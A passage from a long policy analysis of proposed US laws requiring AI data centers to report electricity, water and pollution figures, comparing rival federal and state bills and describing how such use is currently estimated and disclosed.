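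Murphy's solution was to publish figures without naming the sites, but anonymous figures don help people who want to know about a nearby data center. A compromise amendment from the Office of Senator Durbin (2026) would let local governments request the reports on sites that affect them, while the public would see only regional totals.

Opponents also object on security grounds. Dan Diorio, the Coalition's vice president of state policy, told Willson that disclosure could "unnecessarily put a target on their backs". Data centers' users include hospitals, banks and police forces. The groups opposing AB 1577 said that details such as air temperatures and types of on-site generation could together show attackers where a site was vulnerable.

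The federal bill would not require data centers to report air temperatures, and an annual water total would be little help to a saboteur. Large data centers are also hard to hide, since anyone can find them in permits and satellite images. Details of backup power are more sensitive, because an attacker might use them to judge how long a site could run without the grid. The bill would require data centers to report how much power comes from backup systems, and it expressly lets the EPA withhold only the commercial information covered by Exemption 4. The agency might be able to protect sensitive details in other ways, such as by collecting fewer of them, but the bill does not mention security.

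### Singling out one industry

Diorio also told Willson that reporting bills penalize one industry "while other industries do not have that same accountability". The opponents of AB 1577 argued that electric vehicles and new factories are also raising electricity demand, so figures for data centers alone would show only part of the increase. A town might reject a data center that published its water use and accept a business that used more water but did not have to disclose it.

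One of the industry's better arguments is that the bill would single out AI data centers. Federal law requires many factories to report their toxic releases, but it imposes no general duty to publish electricity and water use. Under the bill, a 60 MW AI data center would have to file a report, while a cryptocurrency mine or metal smelter of the same size would not.

Supporters can answer that reporting should start with AI because few other industries are adding such large loads so quickly, often in places with no experience of them. The industry's objection could also lead to a broader reporting rule, covering every large user of power and water, rather than to no rule. A broader rule would let a town compare those users more fairly, but it would cost more to run and probably attract more opponents.

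### Competition with China

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. He described it as a way to help the United States compete with China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Broadband and AI Videos Coming Online* (2026). House Republicans similarly promoted the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on who pays for data centers' power, as protecting the country's lead in AI, though neither argument was about environmental reporting.

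The argument about delay is weaker when applied to reporting. A slow permit can delay a data center for months or years, but the 2026 bill would not make a company wait for the EPA before building or running one. Reporting could cause delays only indirectly, for instance if published figures strengthened local opposition or led to stricter rules, outcomes that supporters might welcome.

AB 1577's opponents warned that the reported information could help foreign adversaries as well as business rivals. They also said companies would face risks in California that they could avoid in other states. A federal rule would mostly remove the second problem within the United States, though companies could still build abroad.

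### The Trump administration's position

The administration does not appear to have taken a position on the bill, but one of its agencies already plans a compulsory survey of data centers' energy use. In a letter to Warren, the EIA (2026) said it was running voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area. It planned to test a revised questionnaire in at least three more states before developing the compulsory national survey. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, called the voluntary pilots the cheapest and most efficient way to find out which questions produce good data. To limit the burden, each company would answer only some of the questions.

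The EIA's approach suggests that voluntary and compulsory reporting can be stages of the same system. A voluntary pilot can reveal confusing questions before a compulsory survey collects thousands of answers, and the survey can then reach companies that ignored the pilot. The 2026 bill provides for expert advice and public comment on the reporting requirements, but not for a pilot.

The EPA has shown more interest in helping the industry build. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin wants the country to become the "AI capital of the world" and treats this as one of the agency's main goals, according to the Environmental Protection Network. The group says the agency counts more flexible air rules for AI data centers as progress in its plans for the 2027 fiscal year. In September, PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026) reported that an EPA proposal could also make it harder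 for the public to learn about planned data centers and comment on them. The Environmental Protection Network argues that the country can have the benefits of AI without weaker protections or less scrutiny.

### What companies have promised

Many of the industry's recent promises are about paying for electricity. Portuondo reported in June 2026 that Microsoft and Google had endorsed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have states consider making large users cover the full cost of the new generation and transmission they need. Amazon supported the idea and said it was committed to paying those costs for its own sites. The Coalition had not yet taken a position on the bill, but said the industry remained committed to covering its own costs. None of these statements included a promise to publish environmental data.

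Some companies have gone further. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to publish its water use for each of its US data center regions. In August 2025 Google released an estimate that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and about 0.26 milliliters of water. The estimate didn't include training the model.

These disclosures are useful, but they would not replace site reports. A region can contain several campuses, so a town may not be able to learn from a regional total how much water its own data center uses. Readers can't estimate a site's total consumption from a figure for one request unless the company also publishes the number of requests. Google's estimate does give customers information they couldn't get from a building's electricity meter. A company can publish a new measure like this without waiting for a federal rule, but it can also stop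 publishing it at any time.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute that generally favors light regulation of technology, proposed a more organized voluntary system in 2024. He wanted the government to support common standards for reporting AI's energy use and ask leading developers to commit to them. That would make companies' figures easier to compare, but any company could still refuse to take part.

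### Four questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values. People who think residents have a right to know what a data center uses may support a mandate even if it changes nothing else, while others may see the same figures as a company's private business. But much of the argument depends on four questions that evidence can help answer:

1. How much can the public already find out about individual data centers? If the answer is a lot, the industry's complaint about duplication is much stronger.
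2. Can operators measure their environmental impacts well enough for people to compare one site with another? Diorio warned that reports could give a distorted picture of water and energy use.
3. Does compulsory disclosure lead companies to change what they do? The sponsors hope that it will reduce harm.
4. Could the EPA run the system and enforce it, with no new money and leaders who want to speed up construction?

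## Other proposals, and what Congress has enacted

Many members of Congress who want new data center laws have backed proposals other than the 2026 bill. Some of these proposals would send the reports to a different agency or require them before construction. Others would halt new projects or make data centers pay more of the cost of the electricity grid. So far, Congress has enacted only a version of the grid-cost proposal.

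### Rival disclosure bills

The closest rival is the Data Center Oversight Act, H.R. 10950, which Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on October 29, 2026. It would have the EIA collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centers. According to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026), operators would have to disclose who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, and any supply costs that might be passed on to other customers. They would also have to disclose whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials, and whether the site was within 1,000 feet of a home, school, hospital or national park.

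Vindman's bill avoids two weaknesses of the 2026 bill by covering sites that companies have proposed but not yet built, and by allowing fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. Under the 2026 bill, the EPA could fine only operators that had filed nothing six months after the due date. By then, the maximum fine under Vindman's bill would have reached about $180 million.

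Vindman's bill looks narrower on the environment. Edwards mentions no questions about air pollution, noise or electronic waste, and the EIA, an energy statistics agency, has little experience with them. But the agency knows how to run energy surveys and already plans a compulsory one for data centers, so it could probably start sooner than the EPA.

Representatives Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Greg Casar of Texas, both Democrats, introduced an older bill, the Data Center Transparency Act (H.R. 6984), in January 2026, together with the PRICE Act (H.R. 6983). Portuondo (2026) reported in *Democrats target data centers' energy, water use* that the two bills would make data centers report their water use, meet renewable energy targets and generate all the electricity they consume. Generating their own power would keep data centers from competing with households for grid electricity. But unless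 the renewable targets were strict, it could also put many more gas turbines near homes, which would make the pollution figures required by the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act even more useful to neighbors.

A bill from Representative LaMonica McIver, another New Jersey Democrat, would require companies to announce plans for an AI data center before they commit to a site. Under the March text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), the announcement would have to come at least 180 days before a "definitive step," such as signing a binding land purchase or option, agreeing with a utility on a high-voltage power supply, or placing a noncancelable order for large generators. It would give the location, the resources the site would need and its likely environmental impact, which an independent third party would analyze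 at the developer's expense. The company would also have to mail notices to residents and put up signs at the site, and it could not use a nondisclosure agreement with a government body.

McIver's bill has no megawatt threshold. It covers any facility "or portion thereof" designed or modified for AI, which might include a single room of AI servers in an office building. It is clearer than the 2026 bill about shared buildings. If several companies develop, own or operate a site, they must issue one joint disclosure, and each is legally responsible for it. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the disclosure requirement as it does its rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, which carry civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

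Requiring developers to give six months' notice before taking an option on land would be a heavy burden, because landowners could raise their prices and competitors could try to get the same power connection first. Starting the notice period at the first permit application would avoid much of this and still give residents time to respond.

The newest and strictest of these bills is the Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act, H.R. 11175, which Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, introduced in the first week of December 2026. It would create a federal permit system run by a new office in the Department of Energy. According to *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (Edwards, 2026), applicants would have to disclose their expected energy and water use, the sources of both, their arrangements with utilities, the number of permanent jobs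 and the site's expected life span. The office would publish each application within 30 days and take comments from residents. Developers would pay for environmental reviews, and their chances of getting a permit would depend partly on whether they cover the costs their projects create.

A permit gives the government more power than a fine does, because a company that withholds its figures can't build. But a permit system is much more work to run. The department would have one year to write the rules, and from 2028, covered data centers built before the law would need permits too. If the bill covered even half of the 555 operating campuses that Cleanview lists, the new office would face hundreds of applications from existing sites while also deciding on new sites.

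| Bill | Who receives the information | When | Main contents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 bill | EPA | Every year, for operating sites | Energy, water, pollution, electronic waste, noise and light | Possible fine after six months without a report; no amount set |
| Data Center Oversight Act (Vindman) | EIA | For existing and proposed sites | Ownership, energy, water, costs to other customers, nondisclosure agreements | Up to $1 million a day |
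| AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act (McIver) | Local officials and the public | At least 180 days before a definitive step | Location, resources needed, independent environmental analysis | Federal Trade Commission penalties |
| Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act (Dingell) | Department of Energy | Before construction; from 2028 for existing sites | Expected energy and water use, utility arrangements, jobs, life span | No permit |

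Disclosure before construction can't replace annual reports, because it relies on forecasts. A developer's estimate helps a town decide whether to accept a project, but only meter readings can show whether the estimate was right. A campus may stand half empty for years, or use far more water in a hot summer than its engineers expected. If Congress combined Dingell's or McIver's early disclosure with the annual reporting in the 2026 bill, residents could compare a developer's estimates with the reported figures.

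### State laws and bills

Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) compiles 17 measures from 15 states as of March 15, 2026. Most were proposals, but Governor Tim Walz had signed Minnesota's HF 16 into law in June 2025. When the developer of a large data center contacts Minnesota's Department of Natural Resources about water, the department may ask for details before the developer applies for a permit, including the expected water use on the busiest day, in the busiest month and in an average year. The department can then judge whether the source has enough water. This provision gives the regulator a forecast but does not produce a yearly public account of the site's water use.

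Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in the same month. It applies to new electricity customers that need 75 MW or more, whether or not they are data centers. These customers must tell their utility if they are requesting similar service elsewhere, which helps planners avoid counting one project twice. They must also describe their backup generators, because the grid operator may call on them in an emergency. The information is for utilities and grid planners, and the law does not require reports on water or pollution.

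Neither law does what the 2026 bill would do, but some state proposals are more precise than the bill. Eight of the 17 measures on Caltech's list mention peak or maximum water use. Peak use matters because a town needs enough pumps, pipes and treatment capacity for the hottest day of the year. A site that uses 73 million gallons a year would need 200,000 gallons a day if its use were spread evenly, but 730,000 a day if it were all concentrated in 100 hot days. The 2026 bill lists water consumption and intensity, so the EPA would have to add peak use itself.

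California's AB 2619 would require data center owners to report the water they use on site and, separately, the water that power plants withdraw to generate their electricity. The federal bill leaves that decision to the EPA. Owners in California would report under penalty of perjury, which is a much stronger incentive to be accurate than a request for correction.

The March version of Colorado's SB 26-102 would have required new data centers with a peak load above 30 MW to report annually on electricity, total and peak water use, and cooling technology, starting in June 2028. A state department would have published the information. Existing data centers would have had to report only if they expanded by more than 30 MW, so residents near a large campus that had stopped growing would have learned nothing new. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would cover such a campus.

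The text of California's AB 1577 also weakens some of the industry's objections to it. Data center groups complained of duplicate reporting, but the bill would let an owner submit a report already prepared under another state, federal or international law if it met the same requirements. Companies' fears about trade secrets look exaggerated, since the state would publish only anonymous, combined figures. Residents could not look up a particular site, but local governments would receive estimates for a proposed one when its developer applied for a permit.

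### Halting or restricting construction

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want a federal moratorium on new data centers. Food & Water Watch has worked closely with them on the legislation, Portuondo reported. The group also backs the 2026 bill. The two positions are compatible because a moratorium would leave existing data centers running, and annual reports would show what those sites use and emit.

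Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, opposes moratoriums. He argued that they would push data centers "to the places with the lowest standards", probably in communities least able to resist (Siegel, 2026, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*).

Heinrich's argument is strongest against state and local bans, because a developer that can't build in one county can often build in the next, where the rules may be weaker. Under a national moratorium, the developer could only build abroad, but such a moratorium is much harder to pass. Most halts will probably be local, and Heinrich's warning is a good reason to worry about those.

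Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat who leads his party's members on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, is more open to a moratorium. Siegel reported that Pallone would consider pushing for one if Congress could not pass federal guardrails. That prospect could make a reporting bill look like a moderate option to companies and lawmakers who fear a halt.

Markey has also written a U.S. Senate discussion draft that would require a federal certificate before construction could begin on any data center with an energy demand above 50 MW. The Federal Communications Commission would issue the certificate if it found that the project "will not harm the public interest". This is an odd choice of agency, since the commission mainly regulates broadcasting, telephone and internet services. The commission would have to consider air and water quality, noise, light, electricity prices,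 wildlife and jobs. It would check every two years whether the site still complied, and could impose fines based on the duration and seriousness of any violation.

The draft avoids several problems in Markey's 2026 reporting bill. It counts a group of buildings as one data center only if they have the same owner and are in the same utility area, so unrelated neighbors would not be combined. It covers large data centers whether or not they run AI, so nobody has to decide how much AI work a data center must do to be covered. Unlike Markey's bill, which authorizes no funding, it also authorizes a total of $850 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for pollution monitoring, noise reduction, and help for state and local governments, although Congress would still have to provide the money.

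The draft also supports the industry's suspicion that reporting could lead to tighter control. Markey has called transparency a first step, and his draft shows what he might want next. But Congress would have to pass those controls separately, and a member who opposed them could still vote for the reporting bill.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress has found it much easier to agree that data centers should pay for the electricity system they need. On September 16, 2026, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, by 417 votes to 3 (CBS News, *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*, 2026). Republican leaders used a fast-track procedure that required a two-thirds majority.

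Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored the bill. The version that a House subcommittee approved in June would have required developers of projects of 100 MW or more to pay the full cost of new power plants, transmission lines and other grid upgrades, according to Argus Media. That version largely followed a pledge that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had made to President Trump in March. The version that the full Energy and Commerce Committee later approved would only have states consider a federal standard, according to Siegel. State regulators can generally decline to adopt such a standard after considering it.

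The bill's weakness helps explain its large majority. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way as states adopted special electricity rates for large customers (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). ClearView also thought the Senate unlikely to pass it before the midterm elections. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had introduced a Senate version, S. 5028, but Senator Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, said of data center legislation that he did not "have that identified as a priority" (E&E News, *House committee narrows data center energy bill*).

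Food & Water Watch's *False Promises, Deceitful Accounting of Data Centers’ “Bring Your Own Power” Pledges* (2026) argues that data centers with their own generators still pollute the air, strain water supplies and raise the price of natural gas for everyone else. The group wants to stop new construction, so it has an interest in stressing these problems, but it is right that paying for power does not remove the harm of producing it. A company could pay all its grid costs and still run turbines beside a school, and a law on electricity rates would not require it to tell the school what the turbines emit.

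### What BAAJA requires

Congress went further on costs in BAAJA. Heinrich and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, both Democrats, introduced it in September with two Republicans, Lee and Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, with support from 15 Democrats (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House approved it 249 to 176 on December 1 (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*), and Trump signed it two days later.

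Most of the law concerns energy and infrastructure projects in general. Geman (2026) explains in *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* that it limits lawsuits over permits, restricts the scope and length of some environmental reviews, and protects permits that agencies have already issued. It also gives the federal government more authority over large transmission lines. Business groups and both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries supported the law. Many large environmental groups and most Democrats in both chambers opposed it.

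For data centers, the main change is financial. In August, Heinrich had proposed making large users pay for the grid upgrades they need, because he did not trust the companies' promises to the White House. "Pledges are great, but show me the reality," he said. BAAJA directs federal regulators to impose a similar requirement. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimated that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the bill, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Heinrich's office said this would be spread over a decade. The estimate predates the Senate vote, and regulators still have to carry out the law, so the real figure could be quite different.

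Whitehouse said BAAJA would end "data center free-loading", according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Some supporters of tougher rules already fear that Congress will weaken BAAJA. An unsigned draft letter to House leaders, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), objects that the Senate has passed another bill, S. 5854, that would create exemptions for data centers.

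BAAJA will also require utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately from their other sales, according to a fact sheet from Heinrich that Edwards cites. Those figures could be useful in disputes over household bills because they would help show how much of a utility's growth comes from data centers. They would also cover data centers that do no AI work, which the 2026 bill leaves out.

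Even so, the duty provides only a fraction of the information the 2026 bill would require. It covers electricity but not water, pollution, noise, light or discarded hardware. Utilities can measure how much power they deliver, but they don't normally know how much of it goes to computing rather than cooling. They also can't report electricity that a data center generates for itself, because they don't sell it. Suppose a campus uses 100 MW continuously and generates 60 MW of that with its own gas turbines. The utility would report sales of about 350,000 MWh a year. Its report would omit the other 526,000 MWh, which the campus generates by burning gas and polluting the air at the site.

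Residents may also be unable to find figures for a local campus. If a utility reports one total for all its data centers, residents can learn a single site's use from it only if the utility serves just one. The 2026 bill has a similar weakness, but it would let the EPA require operators to provide figures for each site.

BAAJA could reduce what the public learns about some future projects. Before federal agencies approve a project, the National Environmental Policy Act requires them to assess its impacts and lets the public comment. Many data centers on private land don't go through this process, but some need a federal permit for the site or its power supply. People living near those data centers may learn less from a shorter review with a narrower scope.

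### Prospects in the new Congress

The 2026 bill and the rival bills will almost certainly lapse on January 3, 2027. Dingell can't have expected Congress to pass a new permit system in its last month, so her bill is best understood as a proposal for next year. Markey, Beyer and Barragán could reintroduce theirs as soon as the new Congress meets.

Its best chance is in the House, where Democrats will have the majority. Pallone is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Barragán, Dingell and Menendez sit. Another senior Democrat on the committee, Paul Tonko of New York, said during the debate over the Ratepayer Protection Act that it would be "a mistake for Congress not to do more". Public opinion also favors action. Edwards notes that a Pew survey in September found Americans had become more negative about data centers' environmental and economic effects since the start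 of the year.

The committee's Democrats would first have to choose among their own proposals. The EPA, the EIA and the Department of Energy can't all run the main reporting system without duplicating a lot of work, and members who want permits or a moratorium may see annual reports as too weak. The obvious compromise is to combine the bills, requiring estimates before construction and measured figures afterward, but a bill with more requirements will be harder to pass in the Senate.

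Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so the sponsors would need Republican support. The most likely Republican supporters are Josh Hawley, who pressed for a compulsory energy survey and was one of only two Republicans to vote against BAAJA, and John Curtis, who has his own transparency bill. Their two votes would almost certainly not be enough.

Trump could also veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. He signed BAAJA, which imposed some obligations on data centers but also gave companies faster permits. The 2026 bill offers companies nothing in return for reporting.

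A Democratic House could get some information without a new law. Its committees can ask companies for their energy and water figures, call executives to testify and issue subpoenas if they refuse. This would probably produce data on a few large companies for a year or two, rather than a regular record of every large site.

The full 2026 bill is therefore unlikely to become law while Trump is president. A narrower requirement to report electricity and water use, perhaps to the EIA, would have a better chance as part of a larger bill that Republicans wanted to pass. BAAJA was one such bill, but the reporting requirement that came out of it covers only utilities' electricity sales.

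## How much is already known about individual data centers

The sponsors are mostly right that basic information is missing. The public can usually find out where a large data center is, roughly how big it is and which generators its permits allow. It is much harder to find out how much electricity and water the site used last year. Only a few companies publish electricity use for each site, and whether a water figure is available depends on the site's owner and water utility. National estimates don't fill the gap, because researchers produce them without meter readings from most sites.

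### Federal and state surveys

In 2024 the EIA made its first attempt to survey part of the industry, using emergency authority to question cryptocurrency miners. It halted the survey after two companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, according to Kearney of Reuters. The agency has moved more slowly with data centers. For its voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026, EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about electricity use, on-site generation, cooling and PUE at one or more sites.

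A company with ten data centers could therefore answer for one of them, or ignore the request. Senator Warren's office (2026) noted that the pilots would reach only a fraction of the country's sites. The EIA told Warren that it would not treat the answers as official statistics but could use them in published research. In late November, Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results.

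On November 27 the EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872, to start in 2027. It would go to every data center with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, a far lower threshold than the bill's. The EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on it, at a cost of about $1.16 million. That is less than nine hours and about $830 per response, which suggests that reporting energy use alone would be cheap. A report under the bill would take longer because it would also cover water, pollution, noise and discarded hardware.

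The new survey would give the government much better data, but it would not tell residents about a local site. The EIA would publish only combined figures because a 2018 law on official statistics protects individual answers. The EIA had planned to make the survey compulsory, but Voltgrid News found no statement in the November notice on whether companies would have to respond. The notice is open for comment until January 26, 2027.

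The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal under which utilities would list customers using 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. The threshold matches the bill's, but the register is meant for managing the grid, so it is unlikely to cover water or pollution.

A survey may reveal little about data centers if companies can ignore it. The Public Utility Commission of Texas asked data center companies about their water use, cooling systems, electricity demand and on-site power. Fewer than a third replied, according to *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026). The 28 companies that replied described 92 facilities, some of them unfinished. At a hearing in June, Republican state representative Brad Buckley said, "Bad data, bad study."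 The companies that replied may differ from those that didn't, so officials can't safely use the 92 facilities to estimate figures for the rest.

The state tried again in September with an audit ordered by Governor Greg Abbott. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, planned to question more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It published its questions that week (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). The audit may get more replies than the first survey did, since many of these companies need ERCOT's approval to connect new projects.

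### How Berkeley Lab estimates national electricity use

The best-known national figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works for the Department of Energy. Its researchers estimate electricity use from the equipment inside data centers because they can't add up every center's bills. They buy market data on server shipments and use servers' expected lifespan to estimate how many are still running. They then multiply the number of each type by its average power draw, add storage and networking equipment, and multiply the total by PUE to include cooling and other overheads.

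The calculation is simple for an imaginary group of 10,000 identical AI servers. If each draws an average of 5 kilowatts, together they draw 50 MW and use 438,000 MWh a year. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 525,600 MWh. Finding the right inputs is harder. Smith and colleagues estimate that the country had 30.9 million servers running in 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI chips, and that data centers used 192 TWh that year.

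This method can't describe a single site because shipment data don't show where the equipment went or, in some cases, even which country received it. Google and other companies design their own AI chips and rarely disclose how many they install. The main dataset counts the world's supply of these chips as American, although Google rents out some of its chips in the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Taiwan. To apply the formula to one building, a researcher would need to know how many servers it contains, how heavily they are used and how efficient the cooling is, details that companies usually keep private.

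Pollution estimates have a similar problem. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) assumed that every data center used the same mix of power as the grid around it, because information on each facility's power supply was unavailable. Its estimates would therefore treat a campus that burns gas in its own turbines the same as a neighbor that buys all its power from the grid.

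The forecasts are even less certain. The researchers' central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, and changing one assumption at a time shows which assumptions affect it most.

| Assumption changed | Estimated US use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | 649 TWh |
| Companies install 15 percent fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| AI chips last four years on average instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Companies install 15 percent more custom-designed AI chips | 664 TWh |
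| AI servers answering users' requests work harder and use more power when idle | 782 TWh |

The last change has the largest effect. The central estimate assumes that these servers are 20 percent busy in 2030 and draw 20 percent of their maximum power when idle. The alternative raises both figures to 30 percent. Suppose a server can draw up to 10 kilowatts, and its power use rises steadily with its workload. It would average 3.6 kilowatts under the central assumptions and 5.1 under the alternative, an increase of over 40 percent. Companies could check these assumptions against their own records, but outsiders mostly can't.

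The full range is 521 to 843 TWh, with all the low assumptions combined at one end, all the high ones at the other, and some extra allowance for uncertainty. Smith and colleagues think it unlikely that all the assumptions would reach the same extreme at once. The market data also change quickly. Recent forecasts of AI chip shipments for 2030 are up to 50 percent lower than those used in the laboratory's 2024 report, partly because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful chips.

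The bill relies on this work. The bill's finding that demand should "double or triple again by 2028" matches *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024), the Department of Energy's announcement of the laboratory's earlier report. That report forecast that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 1.8 to 3.3 times the 2023 level.

The Berkeley researchers also support part of the sponsors' case. They wrote that the lack of data "significantly limits the analysis" and called for continuing reports on each facility's size, energy and water use, power source, cooling, backup power and computing equipment. The bill's list includes most of these items, but the researchers could do much of their work with confidential data, without the EPA publishing it.

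There is a precedent for collecting energy data when supplies are strained. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a paper advocating data center transparency, notes that Congress created the EIA's predecessor in 1976, during energy shortages.

### Where the bill's water forecast comes from

The bill's forecast that hyperscale data centers will consume 16 billion to 33 billion gallons of water a year by 2028 also comes from the 2024 Berkeley report. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, gives the report's original range as 60 billion to 124 billion liters, which is about 16 billion to 33 billion gallons.

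The forecast counts only water that hyperscale sites consume directly, mostly by evaporating it for cooling. It includes sites that do no AI work, but leaves out smaller data centers, water returned to the sewer, and water used to make chips.

The largest omission from the bill's water figure is the water that power plants consume to supply data centers' electricity. The Berkeley researchers estimated this at nearly 800 billion liters (about 211 billion gallons) for all US data centers in 2023, 12 times the 66 billion liters that the data centers consumed directly. Readers could easily mistake the bill's figure for the industry's total water use, which is far higher. The comparison can also make the industry's water use seem too high, because much of the power plants' water evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, often far from the data center.

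Data centers of every kind directly consumed about 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023. The low forecast for hyperscale sites in 2028 is below that total, so the forecast does not necessarily imply rapid growth, but the high forecast is nearly double it. Actual use will depend largely on how many AI chips companies install and how they cool them.

The water estimates, like those for electricity, are calculated rather than added up from meter readings. The researchers simulated how much water different cooling systems need in different climates, then applied the results to their estimates of computing. This may be accurate enough for the country as a whole, but individual sites differ enormously. A data center with an average computing load of 40 MW would use about 9 million gallons a year if it needed 0.1 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, and 139 million gallons if it needed 1.5 liters.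 A town needs to know how much its own data center would use. The laboratory's 2026 update covers electricity, so the water forecast in the bill still rests on assumptions from 2024.

### What permits, utilities and companies reveal

Air permits are often the best public record of a site's generators. A company usually needs one from a state or local agency before it installs large gas turbines or a group of diesel generators. The application lists the size, fuel and expected emissions of each machine, so neighbors can learn about a planned power source earlier than they would from an annual report under the bill.

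However, a permit mainly shows what a company is allowed to do. A diesel generator permitted to run 100 hours a year might run only 12, and an old permit may list machines the company never installed. Regulators often require records of actual fuel use or running time, but residents may have to request them. Air permits also do not cover the electricity a site buys or the water it uses.

Electric utilities know how much power they deliver to each customer, but they generally treat customers' bills as confidential. Published sales figures can still show the effect on a whole state. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) reports that data centers grew to almost a quarter of Oregon's electricity use within a decade and accounted for 96 percent of the growth in its power sales since 2020. These figures don't identify the sites responsible. BAAJA's new utility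 reports will have the same limitation wherever a utility serves several data centers.

Water records vary more. Public-records laws apply to most city water departments, so a resident can ask for a large customer's use, though the city may refuse. These laws usually don't cover private water companies. State registers of water withdrawals are little help when a data center buys from a utility, because they record the data center's use as part of the utility's total.

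Some companies publish more than the law requires. Google has reported annual water use and PUE for data center campuses that it owns, and Meta has reported both electricity and water use by location. A single site can use far more than the national average. Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 1 billion gallons of water in 2024, equal to nearly 6 percent of the Berkeley estimate for all US data centers in 2023.

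The industry can fairly cite these reports as evidence that publishing site figures is practical and doesn't ruin a business, but they also weaken the argument that such figures must stay secret. The reports' main limitation is incomplete coverage. Google's list gives less detail for space it rents in other companies' buildings, Amazon has published efficiency ratios but no total for each site, and many landlords report only combined figures for their properties. Companies usually publish a year's figures in the middle of the next year, when a fast-growing site may already be much larger.

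Outside researchers can estimate some of what companies leave out. Epoch AI, for example, uses satellite images to count and measure cooling equipment, then estimates how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use. The method can reveal a new building within months. But it measures capacity rather than actual use, and a half-empty hall may look the same from above as a full one.

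The same problem affects larger studies. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the 403 sites it studied caused more than 52 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions over a year. Fortune reports that the study estimated their electricity use at roughly 82 TWh. The sites' average capacity was about 40 MW, so this implies that they ran at around 58 percent of capacity. That is a plausible average, but a 40 MW site running at 40 percent would use half as much electricity as one running at 80 percent.

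The EIA had to make a similar assumption about cryptocurrency mines. According to Shehabi and colleagues, the agency identified 137 mines and found the capacity of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. It estimated that they used about 70 TWh a year by assuming they ran at 80 percent of capacity. Determined researchers can find most large sites, but they still have to estimate how much power the sites use.

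### Nondisclosure agreements and disputes over records

No national count of nondisclosure agreements appears to exist, but evidence from Virginia suggests that they are common. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby, a student there, sent public-records requests to 31 local governments with existing or proposed data centers. They reported in 2025 that 25 had signed nondisclosure agreements. Some secrecy is normal while a company is negotiating for land, since a well-known buyer may have to pay more, but that reason no longer applies once the company has bought the land and opened the site.

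Nondisclosure agreements can't override a public-records law, but they can make officials more reluctant to release information and leave residents to fight for it. In 2021, a reporter from *The Oregonian* asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, for Google's water use. The city argued that the figures were a trade secret. When the county district attorney ordered their release, the city sued to keep them private, with Google paying its legal costs. The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the records, which showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water.

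Milwaukee Riverkeeper, an environmental group, sued the city of Racine, Wisconsin, in September 2025 for records about a nearby Microsoft data center. The city soon released a forecast that the data center would use up to 8.4 million gallons of water a year, less than 3 percent of Google's use in The Dalles. Publishing such a low figure earlier would probably have helped Microsoft. Residents will need later records to check the forecast.

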